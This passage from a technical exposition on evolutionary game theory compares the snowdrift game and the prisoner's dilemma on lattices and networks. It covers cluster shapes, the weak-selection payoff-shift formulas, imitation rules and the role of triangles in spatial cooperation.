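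Fu and colleagues call positive values of g positive assortment and negative values negative assortment. Measures of assortment usually compare the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours with their share of the whole population, whereas g compares it with one half. If 20 per cent of players cooperate and 30 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours do, cooperators meet each other more often than by chance, but g is 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4.

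At high cost, g would be negative even in a well-mixed population, which has no clusters. There, a fraction 1 - v of each cooperator's partners cooperate, so g = 1 - 2v, which is negative when v is above 1/2. On the lattice, g reaches zero at a lower cost, v = 0.32, where half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate. That is more than expected by chance if cooperators make up less than half of the lattice at that cost, and less than expected if they make up more than half.

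The change of sign also limits a rule of thumb that Fu and colleagues propose for experiments with microbes, that compact patches of cooperators suggest a prisoner's dilemma and thin or fractal ones suggest a snowdrift game. In their own simulations, cooperators in a snowdrift game with a low cost of cooperation form one large cluster with a high g. Compact clusters are therefore compatible with either game, although thin clusters are still evidence for a snowdrift game.

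### Do the branches cause the loss of cooperators?

A lattice limits whom a player meets, and it also makes players compete with the neighbours they have just played. This competition reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game even without clusters, because when a cooperator and a defector play each other, the defector earns 2v more and so enters the competition ahead.

In the well-mixed population of Hauert and Miękisz, where each player has k games, one of them against the player it is compared with, the stable share of cooperators falls from 1 - v to

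1 - v(k + 1)/(k - 1).

At v = 1/2 with eight games, the share falls from 50 to 36 per cent. This drop of 14 percentage points is about as large as the loss Fu and colleagues found on their lattice, so thin clusters may not be needed to explain most of that loss.

The formula also gives zero cooperators at v = (k - 1)/(k + 1), which is 7/9 for eight games. A lone cooperator on the lattice has the same threshold, for the same reason. When cooperators are very rare, each one plays only defectors and is compared with a defector that has met no other cooperator. With three, four or six neighbours, the threshold is 1/2, 3/5 or 5/7. So cooperation can die out when the cost of cooperating is high, even in a population where no clusters can form.

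Hauert and Miękisz make this comparison directly, using a model that gives every player new random neighbours before each change of move. Players still compete with someone they have just played, but clusters can't build up. In a large population, the share of cooperators settles at the value given by the formula. On a lattice of 100 by 100 players with four neighbours each, where clusters can form, the share was higher at every cost of cooperation. The lattice therefore always helped cooperators relative to the reshuffled population, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

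This partly revises the explanation that Hauert and Doebeli gave in 2004. Clusters of cooperators, even loose ones, offset some of the disadvantage of competing with one's own partners, but at high cost they don't offset all of it, and the share of cooperators stays below 1 - v. The structure of the lattice also matters. On a random network with four neighbours per player, which has far fewer short loops, the share of cooperators was between those of the lattice and the ordinary well-mixed population.

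However, the simulations behind the revision used weak selection, so payoffs had little effect on who copied whom. The sharply branched patterns in the 2004 study depend on payoffs having a stronger effect. The weak-selection simulations don't show that clusters would still help with eight neighbours under proportional imitation.

The right baseline depends on the question. The ordinary value of 1 - v is the level of cooperation in a mixed population before its members begin to deal only with their neighbours, and cooperation in the snowdrift game usually falls below that level afterwards. The reshuffled population is a better baseline for measuring the effect of clustering itself, because it differs from the lattice only in having no lasting neighbourhoods.

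### Where does the shape change?

Taylor and Day's commentary places the change from compact to branched clusters where cost equals benefit, but cooperators in the snowdrift game die out before cost reaches benefit. Converting the thresholds from v to the original costs shows where the shape changes with eight neighbours.

| v | Cost c as a share of the benefit b | What happens to cooperators |
|---|---|---|
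| 0.1 | 18% | above this, fewer than in a well-mixed population |
| 0.32 | 48% | above this, most of their neighbours defect |
| 0.78 | 88% | they die out |
| 1 | 100% | the snowdrift game becomes the blizzard game |

As the cost rises, clusters go from compact to thin when it is about half the benefit, well inside the snowdrift game.

Raising the cost above the benefit would not bring back compact clusters. In the blizzard game v is greater than 1, and a cooperator on a flat edge has a lower payoff than the defector facing it once v exceeds 5/6. Even a large block of cooperators placed on the lattice would therefore retreat along its straight edges. The compact clusters in the commentary's illustration belong to the prisoner's dilemma that Hauert and Doebeli simulated, which is the donation game at low cost.

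The commentary also says that cooperators in branched clusters die out because defectors exploit them, but they die out only when the cost of cooperation is high. Over most of the range in which clusters are branched, cooperators survive, though in smaller numbers than in a well-mixed population.

A donation game with compact clusters of cooperators can also be turned into a snowdrift game by raising S while keeping T, R and P fixed. For example, cooperators can survive in a donation game with T = 1.1 and S = -0.1, where u is 1/11. If S is raised from there, the game becomes a snowdrift game as soon as S is positive. But a lone cooperator earns 8S, which is less than the 1.1 earned by the defector beside it until S reaches about 0.14. A cooperator in a line earns 2 + 6S, which is less than the 3.3 earned by the defector beside it until S is about 0.22. The cooperator at the tip of a branch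 starts to earn more than the defector in front of it at S = 0.014, but defectors along the sides of the branch still earn more than the cooperators beside them.

When a cooperator's payoff against a defector is only slightly above P, the game is already a snowdrift game, but the payoffs still favour broad clusters over thin ones. Cooperators in a thin cluster earn too little from defectors for the cluster to persist.

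## Can the effect of the network be written as a change of payoffs?

The effect of the network can be written as a change of payoffs if payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) showed that, in that case, a game on a network where everyone has k neighbours behaves like a game in a well-mixed population with slightly different payoffs. R and P stay the same, S becomes S + D, and T becomes T − D. D depends on the game, on k and on the rule for changing moves, and it can be negative.

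*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) calls this change of payoffs the Ohtsuki-Nowak transformation. Because it leaves T + S unchanged, it moves a game along a diagonal of the T-S plane. A snowdrift game with shared costs stays on the line T + S = 2, and a donation game stays on T + S = 1. The network therefore acts like a change in cost, and it can turn a snowdrift game into a prisoner's dilemma or the reverse.

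### Where the shift comes from

In Ohtsuki and Nowak's model, a player's fitness is 1 - w + w times its payoff. Weak selection means w is close to zero, which in biology describes a game that is only one of many influences on reproduction. If w = 0.01, and a cooperator with a payoff of 6 competes for an empty site with a defector whose payoff is 3, their fitnesses are 1.05 and 1.02, so the cooperator wins 50.7 per cent of the time.

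With w this small, copying is almost random. Clusters form and dissolve quickly, while the share of cooperators, x, changes slowly. We can therefore first calculate how much players cluster when payoffs don't matter, and then use that to find whether the payoffs raise or lower x.

The first step is the link count that gave p - q = 1/3 for four neighbours, where p is the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and q the same probability for a defector's neighbour. For k neighbours the difference is 1/(k - 1), and

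p = [(k - 2)x + 1]/(k - 1) and q = (k - 2)x/(k - 1).

For the second step, take a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours, one of whom may copy the other. Each has k - 1 further neighbours. Pair approximation assumes that the competitor's move doesn't affect what these others do, so (k - 1)p of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperate, which is (k - 2)x + 1. That is the average for one definite cooperator and k - 2 players drawn at random from the whole population. In the same way, the defector's other neighbours amount to one definite defector and k - 2 random players. With F and G as the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector in a well-mixed population, the two competitors earn

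cooperator: S + R + (k - 2)F,

defector: T + P + (k - 2)G.

Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by k - 2 gives

F - G + (R + S - T - P)/(k - 2).

The equation for a well-mixed population has only the term F - G. Raising S by D and lowering T by D adds D to F - G, whatever the share of cooperators. The extra term that the network adds under this rule is therefore equivalent to this change of payoffs, with D equal to that term.

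The same sum separates the two effects of a network. In Hauert and Miękisz's reshuffled population, a player meets its competitor and k - 1 random partners. Clustering replaces one of those random partners with a player of the same type, which raises a cooperator's payoff and lowers a defector's.

The derivation requires a very large network without short loops, in which each player has more than two neighbours. A random network with the same number of links for everyone comes close to this because short loops become rare as it grows, whereas a lattice has many short loops however large it is.

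### Three rules, three shifts

The calculation above is for pairwise comparison, which is the Fermi rule with a very small β. Ohtsuki and Nowak find the same D for the birth-death rule, under which players reproduce in proportion to fitness and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. They also treat the death-birth rule and a rule they call imitation. Under imitation, a random player keeps its move or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to its own fitness and each neighbour's. This rule differs from both proportional and unconditional imitation.

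| Rule | D |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, birth-death | [(R - P) + (S - T)]/(k - 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(R - P) + (S - T)]/[(k + 1)(k - 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(R - P) + 3(S - T)]/[(k + 3)(k - 2)] |

R - P is how much more cooperators gain than defectors from being next to their own type. S - T is a cooperator's payoff minus the defector's when the two competitors play each other, and it is negative in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. With four neighbours, the weights of R - P and S - T are 1 to 1 under pairwise comparison, 5 to 1 under death-birth, and 7 to 3 under imitation.

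S - T matters little under death-birth because the competitors rarely play each other. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024), which extends the approach to larger groups, describes death-birth as competition between a player and its neighbours' neighbours. Under imitation, the revising player competes with its neighbours, who also compete with each other, so the weights fall between those for death-birth and birth-death.

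All three shifts shrink as k grows, and with very many neighbours the network behaves like a well-mixed population.

### The rule b > kc

In the donation game, both gains from defecting equal c. The transformation changes them equally, so the sign of the new S alone decides the outcome:

- pairwise comparison: S + D = -kc/(k - 2)
- death-birth: S + D = k(b - kc)/[(k + 1)(k - 2)]
- imitation: S + D = k[b - (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k - 2)]

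Under pairwise comparison this is always negative, so defectors take over. Cooperators take over under death-birth if b > kc, as in the earlier calculation, and under imitation if b > (k + 2)c. With b = 3, c = 2 and four neighbours, pairwise comparison makes the dilemma harsher by lowering S from -2 to -4 and raising T from 3 to 5. For the same values, D is zero under death-birth. If b rises to 10, R is 8, and death-birth gives S = 0.8 and T = 7.2, which is a harmony game. Under imitation the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because b would have to exceed 12 for cooperators to take over.

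These conditions match those that Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) had derived from a different question in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. They asked when a single cooperator among N - 1 defectors has a better chance of taking over the population than 1/N, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference. Hauert reports that in simulations with 100 players, b > kc predicts the answer very well but is slightly too favourable to cooperators, and that the errors grow with k. The rule works reasonably well even on networks where some players have many more neighbours than others, if k is the average number of neighbours.

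The agreement also settles a discrepancy between papers. The preprint by Roca and colleagues gives the same three formulas but swaps the labels for death-birth and imitation. With those labels, death-birth would require b > (k + 2)c, which contradicts the known rule. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) and *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) both use the original death-birth formula, with the factor k + 1.

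A benefit-to-cost rule is enough for the donation game because the two gains from defecting are equal. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) extends its mathematical treatment to other games with this property. Where the gains differ, a network can change a prisoner's dilemma into something other than a harmony game. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples for the death-birth rule with three neighbours:

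| | R | S | T | P | D | New S | New T | New game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | snowdrift |
| Second example | 15 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 13 | stag hunt |

In the first game, half the population ends up cooperating. In the second, cooperators take over only if they make up more than 5/7 of the population at the start. The sign of T + S - R - P determines which game comes next, as it does with relatedness and competition between groups.

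### The snowdrift game with four neighbours

For the snowdrift game with R = 1, S = 1 - v, T = 1 + v and P = 0, the new payoffs are S = 1 - (v - D) and T = 1 + (v - D), so the network has the same effect as replacing the cost ratio v with v - D. The stable share of cooperators is therefore 1 - v + D, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Under pairwise comparison,

D = (1 - 2v)/(k - 2),

which is positive when v is below 1/2 and negative when it is above. With four neighbours D is 1/2 - v, and the share of cooperators becomes 3/2 - 2v. This produces three ranges:

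- Below v = 1/4, T falls below R, so cooperation is the better choice against either move and everyone ends up cooperating.
- Between 1/4 and 3/4, the game is still a snowdrift game.
- Above 3/4, S falls below P, the game is effectively a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators die out.

In the last range, the network undoes the change of payoffs that created the snowdrift game. Suppose getting home is worth b = 3 to each driver and the snow gradually becomes lighter. In a well-mixed population, cooperators can persist once the cost of clearing the snow drops below 3. On the network, the cost has to drop below 6/7 of the benefit, or about 2.57. At v = 0.8, for instance, players on the network behave as a well-mixed population would at v = 1.1, which is a blizzard game.

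Under pairwise comparison, the network multiplies the distance between the stable share and one half by k/(k - 2), which is 2 with four neighbours and 4/3 with eight. Whichever move would be in the majority in a well-mixed population therefore becomes more common. At v = 1/2, as in the example with b = 3 and c = 2, the network doesn't change the stable share.

The other two rules always help cooperators. With four neighbours, D is (5 - 2v)/10 under death-birth and (7 - 6v)/14 under imitation, and both are positive for every v up to 1. The table gives the resulting shares of cooperators.

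| v | Well-mixed | Pairwise comparison | Imitation | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0 | 43% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0 | 21% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7% | 30% |

The last row is the border with the blizzard game, and cooperators survive slightly beyond it. Under death-birth updating they survive until v = 1.25, where the cost of clearing the snow is 11 per cent higher than the benefit. In that narrow range the network turns a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, whereas under pairwise comparison at high cost it does the reverse.

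In the weak-selection calculation, p - q is 1/(k - 1) whatever the rule, so the clustering is the same in all three cases. It is also the same in the donation game and the snowdrift game. The loss of cooperators above v = 1/2 therefore comes from the term S - T, not from thinner clusters.

### Does the formula match simulations?

Hauert and Miękisz tested the pattern with a selection strength of 0.01 on a lattice of 100 by 100 players with four neighbours each, averaging 100 runs at each cost. Under death-birth, the lattice had more cooperators than a well-mixed population at every cost. Under birth-death, which has the same D as pairwise comparison, it had more at low cost and fewer at high cost. The simulated shares differed somewhat from the predicted ones, partly because selection was not infinitely weak and a lattice has loops. The differences were smaller on random networks.

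The match is looser for the Hauert and Doebeli simulations that made the snowdrift result famous, in which payoffs strongly affected copying. Ohtsuki and Nowak see qualitative agreement, since in both cases the network reduces cooperation when the cost is high. They add that the numbers are hard to compare because Hauert and Doebeli did not study weak selection.

The formula and the simulations differ most over the value of v at which the network starts to reduce cooperation. In the formula, a network helps cooperators up to v = 1/2 under pairwise comparison, for any number of neighbours. With eight neighbours and proportional imitation, Fu and colleagues found that the lattice helped only below about v = 0.1. At v = 0.3, the formula gives 77 per cent cooperators, compared with 70 per cent in a well-mixed population, but the simulated lattice had fewer than 70 per cent. Competition with one's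 own partners therefore explains a loss at high v, but something else must reduce cooperation at moderate v.

The formula also overestimates the v at which cooperators die out. With eight neighbours it gives 7/8, or 0.875, but cooperators in the simulations died out at 0.78. With four neighbours it gives 0.75, but Hauert found extinction at about 0.68 under proportional imitation.

In the donation game, the formula errs in the opposite direction and predicts too few cooperators. The version for pairwise comparison predicts none, whatever the cost of cooperating, but in Hauert's simulations with four neighbours and proportional imitation, cooperators coexisted with defectors when the benefit was more than about 14 times the cost. Strong selection therefore helps cooperators in the donation game but often hurts them in the snowdrift game, and the weak-selection formula can't produce this difference.

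Rescaling the payoffs has no effect under proportional imitation, so making them smaller would not bring these simulations closer to the formula. However small the payoffs are, a player never copies a neighbour who earned less. Under pairwise comparison with weak selection, a player copies such a neighbour almost half the time.

### What the formula leaves out

Under weak selection, the difference p - q stays at 1/(k - 1) because players often copy worse-off neighbours. Roca and colleagues explain that a local change in the number of cooperators then spreads through the population before it can affect the neighbourhood where it arose. Under strong selection, a cooperator with a favourable neighbourhood soon converts those around it, so successful patterns reinforce themselves and p - q depends on the payoffs.

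The formula also leaves out triangles. Pair approximation assumes that a player's neighbours are not neighbours of each other, which is true on a lattice with four neighbours. With eight, two of a player's neighbours are linked with probability 3/7 (the clustering coefficient), so someone who copies a cooperator is probably also next to several of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours. Roca and colleagues found that, under proportional imitation, lattices and random networks gave similar results with four neighbours but clearly different ones with six or eight. The formula can't reproduce this difference because k is the only network property it includes.

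Triangles also weaken the reason death-birth favours cooperation. On a lattice with eight neighbours, each player competing for an empty site is linked to an average of three of its seven rivals, so a cooperator again helps some of the players it competes with. With four neighbours, rivals are never linked, but Hauert and Miękisz point out that they still share half of their partners.

Finally, the formula replaces every cluster with an average neighbourhood. When cooperators are rare, the average cooperator has exactly one cooperating neighbour and faces a defector with no other cooperators nearby. With eight neighbours, this cooperator earns more than the defector up to v = 7/8, like a cooperator at the tip of a thin branch, whereas a lone cooperator does so only up to 7/9. Under weak selection, small advantages and disadvantages average out over many encounters. Under proportional imitation,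 only the player with the lower payoff can switch, so cooperators can lose a branch piece by piece even where the average cooperator would earn more than the defector.

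## How much depends on the rule of imitation?

Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 result contradicted an earlier one. In 1996, Timothy Killingback and Doebeli put the hawk-dove game on a lattice and found that doves, the cooperators, were often more common than in a well-mixed population. In *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini tried to explain the disagreement, and got both results on the same lattice by changing the rule for copying.

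They put 2,500 players on a grid with eight neighbours each and varied the value of the resource as a fraction of the cost of an injury. This fraction is v, the cost ratio of the snowdrift game, so the share of doves in a well-mixed population is 1 - v. Under proportional imitation, the lattice had fewer doves than a well-mixed population over most of the range, as Hauert and Doebeli had found. When everyone revised at once under unconditional imitation, the lattice had more doves, as Killingback and Doebeli had found with that rule. Hauert and Doebeli had also found more doves under unconditional imitation, but reported this only in the supplement to their paper.

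Under a third rule, players kept their own move or copied a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to payoff. The lattice then had more doves than a well-mixed population at low and moderate v, but fewer at high v. The weak-selection formula for this rule predicts more doves at every v, so the shortfall at high v must come from stronger selection, the structure of the lattice, or both.

### Five rules across all the games

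Roca and colleagues made the same comparison for the whole T-S plane. They simulated 41 values each of T and S, with 10,000 players and 100 runs for each game, on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours. They also ran every game on random networks where each player had the same number of neighbours as on the lattice. Both kinds of network limit players to a few fixed partners, but on a lattice with six or eight neighbours, many of a player's partners are also neighbours of each other. Comparing the two therefore separates the effect of spatial arrangement from that of having few partners.

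Their five rules were proportional imitation, unconditional imitation, the Fermi rule, Tomassini's third rule (copying in proportion to payoff), and the rule that EvoLudo describes for Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, in which a player compares itself with all its neighbours at once. Roca and colleagues class those simulations under proportional imitation, but the classification makes little difference because the two rules gave nearly the same results.

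The table shows how a lattice with eight neighbours changed cooperation compared with a well-mixed population.

| Rule | Snowdrift games | Prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | fewer cooperators | hardly any effect |
| Comparison with all neighbours | fewer cooperators | hardly any effect |
| Copying in proportion to payoff | little effect | hardly any effect |
| Unconditional imitation | more cooperators | more cooperators |
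| Fermi rule, β = 10 | fewer cooperators | hardly any effect |
| Fermi rule, β = 0.1 | close to well-mixed | hardly any effect |

Unconditional imitation was the only rule under which the lattice clearly raised cooperation in both games. Roca and colleagues conclude that the difference in rules explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. Nowak and May, like Killingback and Doebeli, used unconditional imitation, whereas Hauert and Doebeli's players copied a random neighbour from among those who had earned more.

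For these comparisons, Roca and colleagues averaged cooperation over a whole quarter of the plane for each type of game, which can hide opposite effects. If a lattice adds cooperators at low v and removes them at high v, the two changes partly cancel. This may be why copying in proportion to payoff looks almost neutral in their results, although Tomassini and colleagues found effects in both directions.

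Noise in copying reduced the effect of the lattice. At β = 10 the Fermi rule gave much the same results as proportional imitation, and at β = 0.1 the outcome was close to that of a well-mixed population. Noise also removed the asymmetry seen under strong selection, where the lattice raised cooperation in the stag hunt by more than it lowered it in the snowdrift game. Under weak selection, the lattice had the same effect on any two games that mirror each other across the line T + S = 1, such as the snowdrift game with T = 1.8 and S = 0.2 and the stag hunt with T = 0.8 and S = -0.8. The weak-selection formula for the Fermi rule predicts this symmetry because its payoff shift depends only on the number of neighbours and T - S, which is 1.6 in both games.

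In their later review, Roca and colleagues call this lack of generality their main conclusion. Details such as the imitation rule can reverse the result, whereas physicists are used to models whose large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on such details.

### Why unconditional imitation helps cooperators

Take a straight front between cooperators and defectors on a lattice with eight neighbours. A cooperator on the front has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5 + 3S. The defector facing it has three and earns 3T. Under unconditional imitation, the defector switches if the cooperator earns more, so the front advances when

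5 + 3S > 3T, or T - S < 5/3.

On the snowdrift line, T - S is 2v, so the front advances when v is below 5/6. On the donation line, T - S is (1 + u)/(1 - u), so the front advances when u is below 1/4. With six neighbours, the front advances when T - S < 2, which holds for every snowdrift game with shared costs.

If cooperators don't advance along a straight front, they don't retreat either. Each cooperator on the front has neighbours in the second row who earn 8, so it would copy a defector only if 3T were above 8, and T never exceeds 2 in the games that Roca and colleagues simulated.

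Under proportional imitation, cooperators decline even at values of v well below 5/6 because the front becomes ragged. Unconditional imitation repairs a ragged front. Suppose v = 1/2 and a branch of cooperators, two cells long and one cell wide, sticks out from a straight front. The defectors at its foot earn 7.5, and the cooperators on the front earn 7 or less. Under proportional imitation, a cooperator on the front may compare itself with one of these defectors and switch to defecting. Under unconditional imitation, it keeps cooperating because a neighbour in the row behind it earns 8.

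The two cooperators in the branch have no neighbour who earns 8. Their best neighbour is a defector with 7.5, so both defect in the next round. Meanwhile the front moves forward on either side and leaves a gap five cells wide where the branch was. One round later, the defectors in the gap copy the cooperators behind them and close it.

Because fronts advance reliably, a small block of cooperators is enough to start a takeover. Hauert had proposed as a rule of thumb that cooperation on a lattice depends on whether a three-by-three block of cooperators can grow. Roca and colleagues confirm this for unconditional imitation with eight neighbours, where the block grows under the same condition as a straight front, and note that a two-by-three block is enough. A random start nearly always contains such a block, so the boundary between full cooperation and full defection in the stag hunt stayed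 in the same place whether a third, a half or two thirds of players cooperated at first. Under proportional imitation, it moved with the initial share of cooperators.

Unconditional imitation with four neighbours doesn't always help cooperators in the snowdrift game. Vainstein and Arenzon (2014), in *Spatial social dilemmas*, simulated the game on a grid of 100 by 100 players who all revised their strategies at once. At T = 1.4, the lattice had more cooperators than a well-mixed population up to S of about 0.24 and fewer above that.

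Raising S could reduce cooperation, even though it gives a cooperator more from each neighbouring defector. At T = 1.4, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.8. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 1 + 3S, which exceeds 2.8 when S is above 0.6. A lone cooperator earns 4S, which exceeds 2.8 when S is above 0.7. The share of cooperators was much lower between these two values of S than on either side.

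### Does anything change at the border between the games?

Hauert and Doebeli attributed their result to the type of game, which they said decides whether compact clusters can grow. Roca and colleagues object that Nowak and May found their clusters in the borderline game, where S = P = 0. If the type of game decided how clusters grow, growth would have to change abruptly as S passed zero, but the payoffs change smoothly there, and so does the stable share of cooperators in a well-mixed population. At T = 1.4, that share is zero at S = 0, about 2 per cent at S = 0.01 and 11 per cent at S = 0.05. When Roca and colleagues used the same imitation rule on both sides of the border, the lattice had similar effects in both games.

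Payoffs may still influence the shape of clusters, even though the objection rules out a sudden change at the border. Hauert and Doebeli compared donation games with snowdrift games that share costs, and most of these games are well away from the border. Vainstein and Arenzon's simulations test this influence more directly, because they raise S while keeping the rule and T the same. At S = 0, the smallest cluster that can grow is a two-by-two block, and the surviving clusters are large and compact. A lone cooperator earns more than the defectors beside it once 4S exceeds T, which happens at S = 0.35. At S = 0.5, clusters are smaller and looser, with much more of their surface exposed to defectors.

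The payoffs do change the shape of cooperators' clusters, as Hauert and Doebeli said, but the change does not happen where the prisoner's dilemma becomes a snowdrift game. Under unconditional imitation, the outcome can change only where a cooperator's total payoff equals that of a defector it competes with. Vainstein and Arenzon find fifteen lines on the T-S plane where this happens with four neighbours. Several cross the border between the two games, but none runs along it.

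Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, uses the same kind of line to map chaos in all four types of game, again with four neighbours, unconditional imitation and simultaneous updates. Aydogmus copies a lattice, changes the moves of a few players in the copy, and follows both versions. The dynamics are chaotic if the two never become the same again. Whether a tiny difference grows at first depends strongly on how many players cooperate at the start. But the same three lines bound the region where differences last, whether the starting share of cooperators is 20, 50 or 80 per cent.

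| Line | A cooperator and a defector earn the same if |
|---|---|
| T = 4/3 | the cooperator has four cooperating neighbours and the defector three |
| S = 2T - 3 | the cooperator has three and the defector two |
| S = (T - 1)/3 | both have one |

Chaos lasts where T is above 4/3 and S is above at least one of the other two lines. This region crosses the border between the two games where T is between 4/3 and 3/2, so it includes some prisoner's dilemmas as well as snowdrift games. On the line of snowdrift games with shared costs, it runs from v = 1/3 to v = 3/4. The donation line touches it only at one corner, where u = 1/4.

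In part of the region, a small enough disturbance dies out, while a larger one keeps the lattice changing indefinitely. Aydogmus checked this on grids of up to 200 by 200 players and over 100,000 rounds. These measurements describe how sensitive the patterns are to disturbances. A chaotic lattice can have many cooperators or few.

### Do cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than average?

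Roca and colleagues offer another explanation for the loss of cooperators in the snowdrift game. A player on a lattice earns its payoff from its neighbours, so its success depends on the local density of cooperators, which is their share among those neighbours. The explanation assumes that a lattice raises local density above the global density, the share of cooperators in the whole population. The population would settle when the local density reached the well-mixed equilibrium of 1 - v, so the global density would be lower than 1 - v.

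The idea works well for the stag hunt. With T = 0.65 and S = -0.65, cooperators in a well-mixed population take over only if they start as more than 65 per cent of players. Roca and colleagues found that on a lattice with eight neighbours and proportional imitation, cooperators took over from a start of 50 per cent. When half the players are randomly chosen to cooperate at the start, about one player in seven has at least six cooperating neighbours out of eight, which is above the 65 per cent threshold. Cooperators in such places do well, and the players around them imitate them.

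For the snowdrift game, the arithmetic is a problem. Every cooperator on the lattice is a neighbour of exactly eight players, so local density averaged over all players equals global density. If x is the share of cooperators, p the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and q the same chance for a defector's neighbour, then

xp + (1 - x)q = x.

If p is above x, q must be below it. The lattice can't raise the local density for cooperators and defectors alike.

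The neighbour frequencies that Fu and colleagues published also conflict with the explanation. At v = 0.32, half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperated, but the explanation requires 68 per cent. At v = 0.7, most clusters consisted of one or two cooperators. A lone cooperator has no cooperating neighbours, and a cooperator in a pair has one out of eight, or 12.5 per cent. Both are below the equilibrium of 30 per cent.

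Roca and colleagues also give an explanation that fits the evidence better. When cooperators form a small cluster in the snowdrift game, the defectors next to them gain more than they do, so cooperators at the edge switch to defecting and the cluster breaks up.

### The role of triangles

Roca and colleagues found that the lattice differed clearly from a random network only when players had six or eight neighbours, under both unconditional and proportional imitation. The effect of the spatial arrangement depends on the clustering coefficient, which is the chance that two of a player's neighbours are linked to each other. On the lattice, this is 0 with four neighbours, 2/5 with six and 3/7 with eight.

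This resolves another disagreement. Cohen and colleagues had found that random networks could support as much cooperation as lattices, while Ifti and colleagues had found that clustering was decisive. Cohen's group used lattices with four neighbours, which contain no triangles, whereas Ifti's used lattices with eight, which contain many.

Roca and colleagues also tested small-world networks, which are lattices with a few links redirected to distant players. Redirecting 1 per cent of the links creates shortcuts across the population but leaves most triangles intact. The final share of cooperators hardly changed under any of the four rules they compared, although the population reached it sooner. The triangles therefore affect the final share more than the distances between players do.

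Triangles tend to put a new cooperator next to several others, which helps cooperation in the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, triangles can hinder cooperation, as Tomassini and colleagues show with an isolated pair of cooperators.

When each site has eight neighbours, two cooperators side by side share four of them, and two on a diagonal share two. On average, each cooperator has three defecting neighbours that also touch its partner and four that don't. Each cooperator earns 8 - 7v. A defector that touches only one of them earns 1 + v, and a defector that touches both earns 2 + 2v. For v between 2/3 and 7/8, a cooperator therefore earns 7 - 8v more than each of the four defectors that touch only it, and 9v - 6 less than each of the three that touch both.

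Under proportional imitation these differences set the chances of copying. The cooperator is as likely to convert a neighbour as to be converted when

4(7 - 8v) = 3(9v - 6),

which gives v = 46/59, or about 0.78. Above this value, pairs tend to disappear. Lone cooperators already earn less than the defectors around them above 7/9, which is almost the same value.

On a large random network, two neighbouring cooperators almost never share a neighbour, so they rarely touch the same defector, and the pair can survive until v reaches 7/8. In the simulations, doves disappeared from the lattice at about v = 0.8 but survived at that value on the random network.

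### How much does a lattice help in the prisoner's dilemma?

Roca and colleagues argue that lattices give cooperators practically no benefit in the prisoner's dilemma unless players follow unconditional imitation. They present this as a correction to Hauert's 2002 survey of lattice games, which found that lattices promote cooperation in a "small but important parameter range" of the prisoner's dilemma.

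The two findings are compatible. With eight neighbours and proportional imitation, Fu and colleagues found that cooperators survived up to u of about 0.15, where the benefit is roughly seven times the cost. This is the point T = 1.18, S = -0.18 on the T-S plane. Roca and colleagues average over a quarter of the plane that extends to T = 2 and S = -1, so cooperators survive on less than a fifth of the donation line within it. The average over the whole quarter is therefore close to zero, even though the effect is real in games with a low cost.

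This range also looks smaller on the T-S plane than it does in terms of cost and benefit. The donation line leaves the simulated area at u = 1/2. Games with u below 0.15 take up 30 per cent of the interval from 0 to 1/2, but only 18 per cent of the line's length within the simulated area.

The rule affects how wide the range is. Hauert found that cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma when players copied in proportion to payoff. Even under unconditional imitation, a straight front of cooperators wouldn't advance with the payoffs that Robert Axelrod made standard for the prisoner's dilemma, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Rescaled to R = 1 and P = 0, they become T = 2 and S = -0.5, so T - S is 2.5, well above the limit of 5/3.

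Roca and colleagues also criticise Hauert's survey for stopping each run after 48 generations. Hauert kept the runs short because a move takes about 25 generations to spread across a grid of 51 by 51 players, so for the first 24 the lattice behaves as if it were infinite. Roca and colleagues reply that a grid of this size needs well over 1,000 generations, because clusters may take a long time to grow and fill it. They say that testing whether a grid is too small requires a larger one, and that stopping early only adds a different error.

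They are right about the length of the runs, and Hauert had warned that some games take extremely long to settle. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators who are slowly dying out may still be present after 48 generations, so short runs can exaggerate their survival. Fu and colleagues' threshold doesn't have this weakness, because they counted an invasion as successful only when a small patch of cooperators had spread to the edge of a 125 by 125 grid of players.

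Hauert claims that the results are almost independent of "the update rule of the lattice", by which he meant whether players revise their moves all at once or one at a time. Roca and colleagues' rejection of this claim is also misdirected. The survey reports that randomness in the players' own rule had a far greater influence and brought results closer to those of a well-mixed population.

### All at once or one at a time

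Nowak and May's players all revise their moves at the same moment. Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that real populations seldom update in sync. They repeated one of Nowak and May's experiments on a 99 by 99 grid, starting from a single defector among cooperators. The elaborate symmetrical pattern was still there after 217 generations when players updated simultaneously, but when they revised one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. This happened from any start that included at least one defector.

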